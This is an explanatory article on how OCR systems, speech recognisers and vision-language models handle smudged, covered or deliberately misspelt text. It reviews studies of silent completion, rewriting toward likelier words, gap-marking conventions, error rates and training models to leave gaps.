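# How language models handle illegible or corrupted input when they transcribe documents and speech

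## How transcription pipelines work and what can happen to an unreadable passage

Transcription turns a page or a recording into text that people can search, copy and store. Software does much of this work. Optical character recognition (OCR) extracts text from images, and speech recognition converts speech to text. Vision-language models, language models that also take images as input, can now transcribe a scanned page directly.

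The input is often damaged. Ink fades, paper tears, a scanner cuts off a margin, or truck noise covers part of a dictation. A person can guess at an unreadable passage, mark it or leave it out, and a program's output can show the same results. People who use the text later often don't have the original page or recording, so they depend on signs in the text that a passage was unreadable.

### From the page or recording to the stored text

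A transcription pipeline turns a page or recording into a stored text or record, usually through capture, recognition, correction, extraction into fields, and storage. In an invented example, a clinic sheet reads "Take 56 mg at night", but water has smudged the 6. The doctor also dictated the instruction, but a truck drowned out whatever came after "fifty".

Some of the loss happens at capture. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, worked with microfilm scans whose pixels are all either pure black or pure white. In such an image, a faint stroke either turns black or vanishes, and a vanished stroke is then indistinguishable from bare paper. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, shrank every page above about one million pixels before passing it to their vision-language models. In its checklist *Healthcare Documentation Quality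 Assessment and Management Best Practices* (2025), the Association for Healthcare Documentation Integrity (AHDI), a professional body for medical transcriptionists, lists distorted audio and clipped dictation among the causes of blanks in transcripts.

Recognition comes next. Traditional OCR software, such as Tesseract, recognises characters or lines with little or no information about which words are likely. It usually works in stages: one program finds the columns and paragraphs, another finds the lines of text, and a third turns each line into characters. If the line-finder misses a faint line, the recogniser never receives it, and the output doesn't show that a line is missing. A vision-language model does all of this in one pass. *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (Pather, Fouché and colleagues, 2026), a test of such models on South African maternity forms, describes how they work.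 An encoder cuts the image into a grid of patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A decoder then writes the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the patches and on everything the decoder has already written.

Many pipelines then correct the text with a spelling program or a language model. Karamolegkou and colleagues tried a version in which the corrector received only the text, not the image. Suppose the recogniser had produced "5# mg" for the smudged dose. The "#" is the last evidence of the smudge, and a corrector that changes the text to "50 mg" removes it. Evidence of the noise in the dictation can be lost in the same way if "fifty [noise] milligrams" becomes "fifty milligrams".

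Extracting text into fields further limits what the output can record. Pather and colleagues gave each model a template to fill in, and their improved template offered three values for HIV status: unknown, positive and negative. None of these means that an answer was written but is now unreadable. A smudged answer has to become one of the listed values or an empty one, and a box that the nurse never filled in also gives an empty value. For one open model, the researchers used a script to remove layout data and leftover HTML from the model's transcription, then had a text-only model fill in the fields. Such a script could easily delete a gap mark written as a tag, and the text-only model has no image to check. The models they tested also didn't flag doubtful readings. When they couldn't read a field, they left it empty, gave the nearest plausible value or invented one.

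The last step is storage. A database column for doses typically holds a number or nothing, so even a careful "5? mg" may not be stored as written. Some systems do keep a record of the gap. According to Houston Methodist's *Full Dictation Transcription Changes*, a notice from a Texas hospital group, three asterisks now mark each inaudible passage, and doctors cannot sign the document until they have dealt with each set. At the Text Creation Partnership, which makes electronic editions of early printed books, typists enter a dollar sign for a character they cannot read, and reviewers turn the sign into a formal gap tag. Both methods depend on the next person recognising an agreed sign.

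### Why some errors are gibberish and others read well

Many traditional recognisers use a method called connectionist temporal classification (CTC). As *STR-Cert* (2024) sets it out, the network divides the line into slices and gives each slice a probability for every character, plus one for an extra "blank" symbol. The program takes the likeliest symbol in each slice, merges repeats and deletes the blanks, so that "-ff-l-yy--" becomes "fly". The probability of a whole sequence of slice labels π₁, π₂, … is a plain product:

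P(π | image) = p₁(π₁ | image) × p₂(π₂ | image) × p₃(π₃ | image) × …

No factor in the formula depends on the labels chosen for the other slices. If the smudged 6 looks most like a "b", the output is "5b mg", because the formula has no penalty for that combination. The same method can also lose text without a trace, because the program deletes blanks and may label a stretch with no recognisable strokes as a run of them.

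A decoder that writes token by token multiplies different terms:

P(text | image) = P(y₁ | image) × P(y₂ | y₁, image) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, image) × …

Each term includes the text so far, so after "Take 5", a decoder trained on a great deal of ordinary writing will give "0" a high probability and "b" a tiny one, even if the smudge looks rather like a b. The model's language prior is the probability it assigns to a text before taking the image or sound into account. *End-to-End Attention-based Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2015) reported that a decoder of this kind implicitly learns a language model, which CTC does not. Adding an additional, explicit language model to the system cut its word error rate (defined below) from 18.6% to as little as 9.3%.

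The two families overlap. *Revisiting N-Gram Models* (2024) points out that researchers have also attached explicit statistical language models to CTC recognisers, which pulls their output towards likely words too. Karamolegkou and colleagues tested systems on printed books in Ancient Greek and Arabic and counted how many of each system's misread words came out as another real word. In Greek the share was 27.2% for five vision-language models together, 21.2% for Tesseract and 17.1% for Kraken, a traditional recogniser trained on similar books. In Arabic the shares were 44.5%, 34.3% and 21.9%. Most misreadings by the vision-language models were therefore still non-words, and one of the five, LightOnOCR-1B, had a share of 16.3% in Greek, below both traditional systems. Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, compared systems against chance and found a sharper difference. A general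 vision-language model's wrong letters formed real words far more often than chance would predict, while those of a traditional pipeline stayed close to chance.

Transcription errors are easier to find when they produce gibberish than when they produce real words. In one case in *The Character Error Vector* (2026), layout software had drawn a single box across several columns, and Tesseract produced almost no correctly spelt words from it. Nguyen and Zang note that a wrong but real word passes a check against a word list. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes the same limit in cleaning the training text for a Tamil language model. The developers built a score to flag garbled documents, and 12 of the 20 flagged documents they read were garbled. But none of their rules could detect an OCR error that had turned one valid Tamil word into another.

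### Why the likelier dose wins

The pull of the prior is easiest to see in numbers. The figures here are invented. Suppose the smudged strokes on the clinic sheet favour "56 mg" over "50 mg" by 3 to 1, meaning that a written 56 would leave such a smudge three times as often as a written 50. Suppose also that "50 mg" is 99 times as common as "56 mg" on sheets like this one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before looking by the weight of the evidence:

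odds for "50 mg" = 99/1 × 1/3 = 33/1

The combined odds are 33 to 1 for "50 mg", a probability of about 97%, although the strokes alone look more like 56. Of 10,000 sheets, 9,900 have 50 and 100 have 56. If this kind of smudge appears on 1% of the 50s and 3% of the 56s, there are 99 smudged 50s and 3 smudged 56s, which is again 33 to 1.

A reader who must give an answer should therefore answer "50 mg", and will be right 33 times out of 34. That answer is wrong for a patient on the unusual dose, as this one is. If the water had removed the digit altogether, the odds would be the prior, 99 to 1 in favour of 50. For 56 to become the more likely reading, the strokes would have to favour it by more than 99 to 1. A clearly written 56 ought to do that easily, though models sometimes replace even legible text with a more likely word, which is called rewriting.

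The answer also depends heavily on where the prior comes from. If this clinic used a drug that comes in 28 mg units, 56 mg would be a common dose there, and odds drawn from general text would be badly off. Language models combine both kinds of evidence in their token probabilities rather than doing this calculation as a separate step, and the transcript does not show how much each contributed.

### What can come out for one smudged word

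For the smudged dose, the possible outputs look like this:

| Output | Text as stored | What a reader without the page can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | Take 56 mg at night | Nothing suggests a problem |
| Silent completion | Take 50 mg at night | Nothing suggests a problem |
| Flagged guess | Take 50 [?] mg at night | The number needs checking |
| Marked gap | Take [illegible] mg at night | A number is missing |
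| Omission | Take mg at night | Something seems to be missing, but only because the grammar breaks |

Silent completion means filling an unreadable passage with plausible text without marking it. In the stored text, the result looks the same as a correct reading, and sometimes it is correct by luck. An omission can be just as hard to see. If the smudge had covered "at night" and the transcript left those words out, it would read "Take 56 mg", which is a complete instruction. Abstention is the general term for giving no reading, whether the output is a marked gap, a blank field or no transcript at all.

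Ordinary misreadings, such as "5b mg", are another possible outcome. Gardella and colleagues distinguish these recognition errors, such as taking an "e" for a "c" on a degraded page, from hallucinations, in which a model produces a fitting word with no visual evidence for it. Fabrication is a plainer word for output that nothing in the page or recording supports. Telling a model to mark unreadable text does not guarantee that it will. Gardella and colleagues told the models that accept free instructions to write "[ilegible]" for unreadable text, but most of the models whose output they compared on a region with no readable content still produced plausible words for it.

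### How people mark what they cannot read

Scholars who edit manuscripts have long had conventions for handling unreadable passages. Many now follow the Text Encoding Initiative (TEI), which publishes a standard set of tags for electronic texts. *Representation of Primary Sources*, a chapter of its guidelines, provides three tags for such passages.

*Gap* marks a place where the editor transcribes nothing, and the editor can record in it the reason and the size of the loss. In a letter by Sydney Smith, three words before the name are illegible, so the editor enters a gap with the reason "illegible" and the quantity "3 words". *Unclear* surrounds text that the editor can read, but not with full confidence. Robert Southey wrote "attention" so hastily that the last six letters are hard to make out, so the editor types the whole word, wraps "ention" in the tag and can add a level of certainty.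 *Supplied* surrounds text that the editor has added from another source or by conjecture, and the editor can name the source and the person responsible. A conjecture in a *supplied* tag may be as wrong as a silent completion, but the reader can see that it is a conjecture and who made it.

Editors use their judgement to choose a tag. In the manuscript of the Elder Edda, rubbing has damaged the last three letters of the word "daga". An editor who can still read them tags them as damaged, a less confident one tags them as unclear, and one who cannot read them at all may supply them, citing the scholar Finnur Jónsson. Two careful editors can therefore mark the same letters differently, which will complicate any test that needs a correct answer about which letters are legible.

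The same tags work for sound. TEI's *&lt;unclear&gt;* covers inaudible passages as well as illegible ones, and its reference entry gives "passing truck" as a possible reason. Professional transcribers have stricter rules. Under the U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy*, a federal court transcriber may write "inaudible" or "indiscernible" only when transcription is impossible, because an incomplete record is unacceptable in court. AHDI's *Verbatim Transcription* (2006) quotes the medical transcription profession's style book, which tells transcriptionists to leave a blank and flag it when a doubtful change could affect medical meaning, and never to "close up" the space so that the transcript looks complete. The court rule pushes transcribers to try harder, and perhaps at times to guess, while the medical rule treats a hidden gap as worse than a visible one.

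### Character and word error rate

Researchers usually score a transcription by comparing it with a correct version, the reference. A program lines up the two texts and finds the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other. It counts substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) and divides by the length of the reference (N):

error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The character error rate (CER) is based on errors in characters, and the word error rate (WER) is based on errors in words. "Take 56 mg at night" has 19 characters, including spaces, and 5 words.

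| Output | CER | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Take 50 mg at night | 1/19 = 5.3% | 1/5 = 20% |
| Take 56 mg at nighf | 1/19 = 5.3% | 1/5 = 20% |
| Take mg at night | 3/19 = 15.8% | 1/5 = 20% |

The wrong dose counts exactly as much as a harmless slip in "night", and by character error rate it counts a third as much as leaving the dose out. In a real pair of errors from Nguyen and Zang, one system wrote "strategicallv" for "strategically", which readers can correct, and another wrote "ACFD" for the agency name "AGFD", which they can't. Each error counts as a single edit. The score for a mark such as "[illegible]" depends on the test's rules.

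Either rate can exceed 100%, because a program can insert any amount of text that is not on the page. In the study by Karamolegkou and colleagues, LightOnOCR-1B got stuck repeating text on 49 Arabic lines, which had an average character error rate of 6,894%. A few such failures can distort an average, so the researchers used the median as their main figure.

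## Legible text with wrong letters

Unlike a smudged dose, a clearly printed misspelling is fully legible. Some users need every letter copied exactly, as with a misspelt name in a contract, an unfamiliar part number or a mistake in a pupil's exercise. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues at Amazon (2026) measured how often vision-language models rewrite such text into likelier words. They tested 15 systems on FaithC4, a set of pages they built for the purpose.

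### How FaithC4 alters a page

The text comes from C4, a large collection of web pages. The researchers altered some words in each passage and then laid the passage out as a one-page document in 9-point serif type. The set has 1,455 pages, 500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean, and an English page holds about 600 words. Besides the original, each English page has three altered versions:

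- Scrambling shuffles the letters inside a word, so "standard" becomes "sdanartd".
- Random substitution replaces every letter, giving something like "xkpmewqi".
- Look-alike substitution swaps letters for similar shapes, as in "stsndord".

The researchers altered only words of four or more letters. Each altered version changes about 5% of the characters on the page. In English, scrambling alters 7.3% of the words, random substitution 4.1% and look-alikes 7.7%. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so for Chinese the researchers skipped scrambling and altered blocks of four characters.

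The altered text serves as the reference. The general-purpose models were instructed to extract all the text and output nothing else, and the instructions didn't mention typos.

The new letters are as legible as the rest of the page, so the model always has enough evidence to transcribe them, as it does with a clearly written 56. A model that writes "standard" for "sdanartd" has made an error, even if a reader might prefer the correction. Tests that hide characters instead check whether a model recognises that the evidence is gone. A few of the look-alikes may be exceptions to full legibility. The researchers sometimes replaced "m" with "rn", and they describe such pairs as indistinguishable at typical reading sizes. Scrambled words don't have this problem, and Tesseract misread only 0.69% of them.

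### Results by class of system

The table shows how many percentage points higher each system's word error rate was on the altered English pages than on the originals. Each range covers the three kinds of alteration.

| Class | Systems | Rise in word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional OCR | Tesseract, docTR | 0.11 to 0.72 |
| Vision-language models specialised in OCR | MinerU2.5-Pro, LightOnOCR-2-1B | 0.10 to 1.40 |
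| Vision-language models specialised in OCR | DeepSeek-OCR-2, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, olmOCR-2-7B | 0.53 to 3.42 |
| General-purpose vision-language models | Gemini-3-Flash | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| General-purpose vision-language models | Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3-VL-4B, Gemma4-E4B, Gemma4-E2B | 0.59 to 3.44 |
| General-purpose vision-language models | InternVL3.5-4B | 3.21 to 6.90 |

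Accuracy on clean text was a poor predictor of accuracy on scrambled text. Qwen3.5-4B had a word error rate of 0.22% on the original pages, lower than Tesseract's 0.31%. On the scrambled pages, its rate was about 2.5%, compared with about 0.5% for Tesseract.

Gemini-3-Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, was the exception in its class, losing at most 0.23 points, about as little as traditional OCR. Its English figures come from 456 of the 500 pages, because the researchers scored only pages that a system had processed successfully in all four versions.

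Lee and colleagues report the same order of classes in all three languages, but their tables show it clearly only in English. In Chinese, the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-4B did slightly better on altered pages than on the originals. In Korean, random substitution raised Tesseract's error rate more than any other system's, by 3.59 points from 40% on clean pages.

They also tested how well models find Amazon product codes in 150 real product-compliance documents. In these ten-character codes, such as B0CNSR37BD, no spelling is more likely than another. Five vision-language models looked for the codes directly in the page images. Seven other set-ups first ran an OCR system, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 pick out the codes from its text. The median F1 score, which combines the share of codes found with the share of answers that were right, was 93.5% for the two-step set-ups and 68.6% for the direct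 ones. But the direct models were all small, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is much stronger, so reading accuracy explains only part of the difference.

### What the rewriting percentages measure

A rise in word error rate doesn't show what a system wrote in place of the printed word. For the scrambled English words, Lee and colleagues sorted the outputs into four groups: the original word ("rewritten"), a string within two edits of the printed one, a string further off but still similar, and something unrelated. The paper reports that Tesseract, docTR and Gemini-3-Flash rewrote 0% of the altered words, Qwen3.5-4B rewrote 27.35%, and olmOCR-2-7B rewrote 58.63%.

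The percentages appear to be shares of only the misread words, because the four groups add up to 100% for every system and none of them includes correct readings. The word error rates also support this. If LightOnOCR-2-1B had rewritten 54% of all the scrambled words, which make up 7.3% of the text, its word error rate would have risen by at least 3.9 points, but it rose by 1.40.

*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, an earlier paper by the same group (Lee, Mohta and colleagues), has a similar table and states that the table covers only words the model failed to transcribe literally.

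Another table in the FaithC4 paper gives the share of scrambled words that each system misread. Multiplying the two shares gives a rough rate of rewriting across all scrambled words, because the misread share also counts words that a system left out.

| System | Scrambled words misread | Misreadings that restored the original | Scrambled words rewritten (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 0.69% | 0% | 0% |
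| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.00% | 27.35% | 0.8% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | 1.96% | 53.69% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.95% | 31.33% | 1.2% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81% | 58.63% | 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40% | 46.37% | 4.8% |

On these numbers, even the worst system rewrote about one scrambled word in twenty.

The earlier study used 1,706 documents based on scientific papers and GitHub pages, and altered a larger share of the words, about 12% in the scientific papers. Tesseract's word-level F1 fell by less than one point, Qwen3-VL-4B's by up to 14 and the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B's by up to 12. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 lost at most 2.9 points in that study but was among the more sensitive systems in FaithC4, so a system's rank depends on the pages.

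A restored word does not by itself prove that a model used a language prior. In that study, when Tesseract misread a look-alike word, it produced the original word in about 15% of cases. If a word is printed with "o" in place of "a", a program that mistakes "o" for "a" will restore the original without any help from a language prior. Scrambled words are better evidence of rewriting, since confusing similar shapes will rarely put several letters back in order.

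### Errors on the unaltered words

Lee and colleagues also found more errors on the unaltered words in scrambled pages. Qwen3-VL-4B misread 0.40% of words on the original pages and 2.93% of the unaltered words on scrambled pages, 7.3 times the original rate. That ratio is the highest among the general-purpose models, but olmOCR-2-7B, an OCR specialist, had a ratio of about 9. Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-4B had identical error rates on the original pages, but their ratios were 1.2 and about 6.

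A scrambled page has roughly 44 altered words and 555 unaltered ones. At the reported rates, Qwen3-VL-4B would misread fewer than two of the altered words and about 16 of the unaltered ones. Most of its extra errors would therefore have little to do with restoring misspelt words.

The researchers suggest that the spreading errors and the rewriting share a mechanism, because systems that show more of one tend to show more of the other. The correlation is loose, though. LightOnOCR-2-1B restored the original in a larger share of its misreadings than Qwen3-VL-4B did (54% versus 31%) but had a lower ratio (4.6 versus 7.3).

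Qwen3-VL-4B misread about 4% of the scrambled words on full pages, but 31% when asked to read a single highlighted word. If the higher rate also held on full pages, the scrambled words alone would account for about 2.2 of the 3.3 points by which its word error rate rose, leaving much less to attribute to neighbouring words. The difference between the tasks may explain some of the gap. Until someone checks how the scoring assigned errors to words, the extent to which errors spread to neighbouring words is less certain than the rise in the total.

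### A look inside one model

To find where rewriting starts, the researchers highlighted one word in yellow on each of 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to reply with only that word. Each of the model's 36 layers updates an internal representation, a list of numbers, for every token. At selected layers, the researchers compared part of this representation for the original page and the altered page, at the last token before the answer. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. They also recorded attention, the weight a layer gives to each part of its input, for the image patches containing the highlighted word.

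The representations of the two pages were almost identical up to layer 12, with a similarity above 0.999, and then diverged. At the last layer, the average similarity was 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for look-alikes and 0.32 for random letters. A scrambled word received about twice as much attention as the original at an early layer and again at a late one, with a dip in between. The altered letters therefore affected the model's processing, and Lee and colleagues conclude that rewriting does not result from a failure to detect them.

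The model rewrote 4.9% of the scrambled words, 6.0% of the look-alikes and none of the random strings, which have no original to recover. The researchers then sorted the scrambled words into four equal groups by how similar their last-layer representations were to those of the original words. The two least similar groups contained no rewrites, the next contained one, and the most similar contained 19. The researchers conclude that the model rewrites a word when its representation stays close to that of the original.

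That conclusion rests on 20 rewritten words out of 409. The paper gives a rate of 4.66% for the closest group, but that figure divides the group's 19 rewritten words by all 409 words. Within the group of about 102 words, the rate is about 19%, so about four in five words whose representation stayed close were not rewritten. The direction of cause is also unclear, because the last layer feeds directly into the choice of the first output token. If the model is about to write "problem" for both pages, its final representations should look alike for that reason alone. A stronger test would be to change the representation and see whether the output changes.

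The model sometimes answered with another word from the same page, such as "innovation" when the highlighted word was "Leonardo" in an article about innovation. The researchers treat this as a more extreme result of the same disruption. But unrelated answers made up 2.8% of replies even for unaltered words, compared with 3.8% to 4.0% for altered ones, so in many cases the model may have failed to find the highlighted word.

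### Telling the model not to correct

The obvious remedy is to tell the model not to correct the text. In an appendix, Lee and colleagues told two models that the page might contain typos, scrambled words or random characters, and that they should transcribe everything exactly and fix nothing. The baselines in this appendix differ from those in the main results, so the figures below are comparable only with one another.

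| Model and instruction | Word error rate, original pages | Rise, scrambled | Rise, look-alike | Rise, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, ordinary | 0.29% | 2.04 | 2.05 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, no corrections | 0.66% | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, ordinary | 0.25% | 1.48 | 1.63 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no corrections | 0.34% | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.50 |

The instruction cut the rise by roughly 30% to 50%. It also made both models worse on clean pages, which cancelled much of the benefit for Qwen3-VL-4B. That model's total error rate fell from 2.33% to 1.73% on scrambled pages, but only from 1.98% to 1.79% on pages with random letters. Using the instruction on an archive where most pages have few misspellings could therefore increase the total number of errors.

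The researchers then turned on step-by-step reasoning together with the new instruction, and the results barely changed. But Qwen3-VL-4B wrote no reasoning and Qwen3.5-4B produced empty reasoning blocks, so the experiment didn't test the researchers' inference that deliberation doesn't help transcription.

### Nonsense words on signs

Work on text in photographs gives better evidence on reasoning. Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, edited a sign from "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL" and another from "PULL" to "PULLa", and models still answered with the ordinary words. The team then collected 1,730 test items, emphasizing isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. People scored 96.8 on this set, compared with 45.3 for GPT-4o and 48.3 for the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The set also includes hidden and low-contrast text, so rewriting doesn't account for the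 whole gap.

Liu and colleagues also compared the probability of the first wrong token with that of the correct one at each layer. Layers that gave more attention to the area containing the text tended to favour the wrong token less, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.80. This is in tension with the conclusion drawn from the FaithC4 probe that attention doesn't determine rewriting. In the FaithC4 data, however, attention was slightly lower in the group with nearly all the rewrites, as Liu and colleagues would predict.

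Their remedy needs no training. It estimates where the text is, finds the layer that attends to it most, and mixes that layer's representation into the final one:

corrected state = 0.9 × final layer + 0.1 × best-attending layer

This raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 48.3 to 53.8 and another small model, Mini-Monkey, from 46.5 to 50.6. A third, LLaVA-NeXT, gained only 0.6. For comparison, the team showed each model its first answer and asked it to check the image again and correct any mistakes. That added 0.3 points for Mini-Monkey and 0.2 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Training on about 10,000 images with edited text added about one point.

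### Is rewriting inherent in these models?

The earlier Amazon study calls plausible rewriting a fundamental characteristic of vision-language models, regardless of how they are trained. Gemini-3-Flash looks like a counterexample, because none of its misreadings of scrambled words were plausible rewrites.

In *When VLMs Trust Context*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) generated 781 images in which a misspelt word appears in a scene that suggests the correct spelling, such as "dolphiin" on a sign beside a dolphin. They asked 15 models for the text inside a red box. The models gave the conventional spelling for 8% to 59% of the images, depending on the model. Gemini 3 Flash did so for 11% and copied the printed text correctly for 88%. These are shares of all the images, so they are not comparable with the "rewritten" column in FaithC4.

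The type of edit probably explains much of the difference. Many of the misspellings in the scenes differ from the real word by a single letter, while scrambling can move most of the letters in a word. The results by word length support this explanation, because one wrong letter leaves nearly all of a long word intact, while scrambling leaves little of it recognisable. In the FaithC4 probe, Qwen3-VL-4B rewrote 8% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters and none of the 138 with eight or more. Cheng and colleagues found that the rate instead rose with length, from 14% for words of four or five characters to 45% for those of ten or more.

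Models do even worse on pages of academic papers with very small edits. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), a report on an OCR model, introduced CHAOS-Bench, a test that changes one character in each of two or three words per page to make them meaningless. The best model in that report preserved an average of 14.15% of the altered words per page. *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) later reported a gain of 3.7% over that result. Models also make such corrections outside artificial tests. *OmniHandwritingOCR* (2026) has examples of models correcting students' own mistakes, and Gardella and colleagues saw models fix some misspellings in archive pages and leave others.

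Some of the restored words in the scenes may be ordinary misreadings. Where the only change was a lowercase "l" for an "i" or the reverse, the average rate was 60%. The team did not run a traditional OCR system on the images, so the results don't show how much of the error comes from letter shapes alone. But the surroundings clearly matter. When the researchers replaced everything outside the red box with plain grey and left the word's pixels unchanged, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 30% to 11% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell from 9% to 2%. Cropping and enlarging the word lowered GPT-5.2's rate to 6%. A moderate blur on the word raised the rate for all 15 models.

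Lee and colleagues explain the differences between systems by the strength of their language priors, which they did not measure. That doesn't easily explain the result for Gemini-3-Flash, since a capable general-purpose model presumably has a strong prior. Another possible explanation, based on Bayes' rule, is that a strong prior does little harm if the model extracts enough detail from the image. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern consistent with this. They gave DeepSeek-OCR, a model that compresses page images heavily, whole pages of random letters. Its precision was 20% with the fewest image tokens, 42% at the next setting and 62% at the one after that. PaddleOCR-v5, which reads in separate stages, scored 90%. *MonkeyOCRv2* reports a 2.6% gain on CHAOS-Bench from training the image encoder to reconstruct the picture, which encourages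 it to keep fine detail.

Model size and reasoning have less consistent effects. Within the Qwen families, Lee and colleagues found that larger models read clean pages better, but the damage from altered words peaked at 4 billion parameters and then levelled off. Cheng and colleagues found that versions of Qwen3-VL with step-by-step reasoning rewrote more than those without it at two sizes (38% against 19%, and 44% against 28%) and about the same amount at the largest. In one case, the printed "uher" appeared in the reasoning text before being questioned and changed to "usher".

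Training on the task itself helped more. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 300 pairs of clear and blurred images, which raised its exact-match rate on clear scenes from 66% to 84%, although the test images were of the same kind as the training images. Vision-language models will always have a prior, but how often it overrides clear print varies so much with training and image presentation that no fixed rate is inherent to them. Gemini-3-Flash's rate was close to zero for scrambled words on plain printed pages, but no model in the scene test came that close to zero on full images.

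Running several models and keeping only the answers they agree on removes some of these errors, but not all. In the scene test, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave identical answers for 474 of the 781 images, and in 16 of those, all three wrote the conventional word. Adding a fourth model removed none of these 16 errors and discarded 165 correct answers.

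## Hidden characters on identity cards, receipts and invoices

Some characters on a worn identity card or a faded receipt are missing entirely, whereas the altered words in FaithC4 were wrong but legible. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this case, called KIE-HVQA. Each of its 400 items asks for one piece of information from a card, receipt or other document after the researchers have blurred or covered part of the answer. KIE stands for key information extraction, the task of pulling named fields out of a page.

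### Three classes of character

Some of the questions come from OCRBench, a general test of text reading, and others from WildReceipt, a collection of receipts. For these questions, software located each character of the answer and damaged some at random. For the rest, the researchers used GPT-4o's image generator and Photoshop to make identity cards and other documents with fictional details.

The researchers sort the characters into three classes, which they explain with a damaged image of the word "Beautiful":

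| Class | Letters | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | B, a, u, f, u, l (6 letters) | Copy them |
| Obscured but recognisable | e (1 letter) | Give the letter and tag it as partly covered |
| Unrecognisable | t, i (2 letters) | Leave a space in the final answer |

The correct final answer is therefore "Beau ful". Most readers would correctly fill in "ti", but the test treats that as an error. The rule makes more sense for a card number, where the visible digits are little help in working out the missing one.

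Two values on a nutrition label show the difference between the classes. The second digit of the carbohydrate value was completely covered, leaving "5?.1 g", and Qwen2-VL-7B answered "54.1g", a silent completion. The middle digit of the sodium value was only partly covered. GPT-4o answered "224mg", and its only error was not tagging the middle digit. The model that the researchers trained gave the same three digits and tagged the middle one.

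The test has a weakness in how characters were labelled unrecognisable. In the conference version of the paper, He and colleagues cropped out each damaged character and asked GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B whether it was visible. Human experts decided only when the two models disagreed, so the labels mostly reflect what those models could make out, and both models were also among those tested. People may be able to read characters that the models can't. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) reports that vision-language models did far worse on words with spliced or overlaid characters, which people could still read. If both models wrongly classify a character as invisible, a system that reads it correctly loses marks.

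### Training a model to leave gaps

He and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, to follow these rules, starting with worked examples. They generated images of words in random fonts with varying damage, and GPT-4o described each image and drafted some reasoning about it. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that accepts only text, used the description to write a fuller argument leading to the answer. The researchers then trained the small model to produce that argument from the original image. Because DeepSeek-R1 couldn't check the descriptions against the images, GPT-4o's mistakes could pass into the training data.

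The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the better ones more likely. The method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times. A rule gives each answer a reward, r, and the program compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage of an answer = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

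Suppose four answers about the covered carbohydrate value receive rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 (invented figures). The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.28, so the advantages are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training raises the probability of the first answer, lowers that of the last and leaves the other two roughly unchanged. A separate penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting version. Some older methods need a second model to estimate each answer's quality, but GRPO needs only the group's rewards.

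The reward rests on string similarity, which is 1 minus the number of edits divided by the length of the longer string. The program calculates it separately for the obscured characters, the clear characters and the final answer, then adds the three with weights:

reward = c₁ × obscured + c₂ × clear + c₃ × final

Scoring the parts separately improved the trained model's results on obscured characters. It scored 44.2 with a reward for clear characters alone, 54.1 with a reward for the final answer alone, and 61.3 with all three rewards together. A later section covers training a model to tag doubtful words.

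### What the KIE-HVQA scores measure

The table gives each system's average over the three measures, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | OCRBench questions | Receipts | Cards | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.3 | 27.1 | 39.3 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 26.9 | 40.5 | 35.0 |
| Trained 7B model, worked examples only | 57.3 | 52.3 | 47.9 | 52.2 |
| Trained 7B model, with GRPO added | 63.1 | 58.1 | 53.8 | 58.1 |

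The paper's abstract calls the 28-point lead over GPT-4o an improvement in "hallucination-free accuracy". But the scores measure string similarity, so 58.1 doesn't mean that 58% of the answers were free of invented text. A model that silently completes "Beau ful" to "Beautiful" makes two edits in nine characters, so its final answer still scores 78 out of 100.

GPT-4o also scored lower on clear characters (22.8) than on obscured ones (36.1), although clear characters should be easier. Poor character recognition is an unlikely explanation, because the gap between the models was much smaller on ordinary key-information questions from OCRBench, where GPT-4o scored 163 and the trained model 183. KIE-HVQA requires models to sort characters into classes, and only the trained model had been trained to do that. Some of the 28-point gap probably reflects familiarity with the answer format.

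The trained model may also have benefited from familiar material, because WildReceipt supplied both test questions and some of the images for reinforcement learning. The model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 31 points on receipts but by only 8 on the OCRBench questions. Receipts also dominate the overall average, since the published figures are consistent only if receipts make up about 60% of it.

The results table also seems to contain copying errors. The rows for the small Qwen2.5-VL model and the 72B version are identical in all 16 columns, and InternVL3-8B and InternVL3-78B have identical scores on cards. If the small model's row is wrong, its listed starting score of 21.5 is unreliable, and readers can't tell how much the training improved the model.

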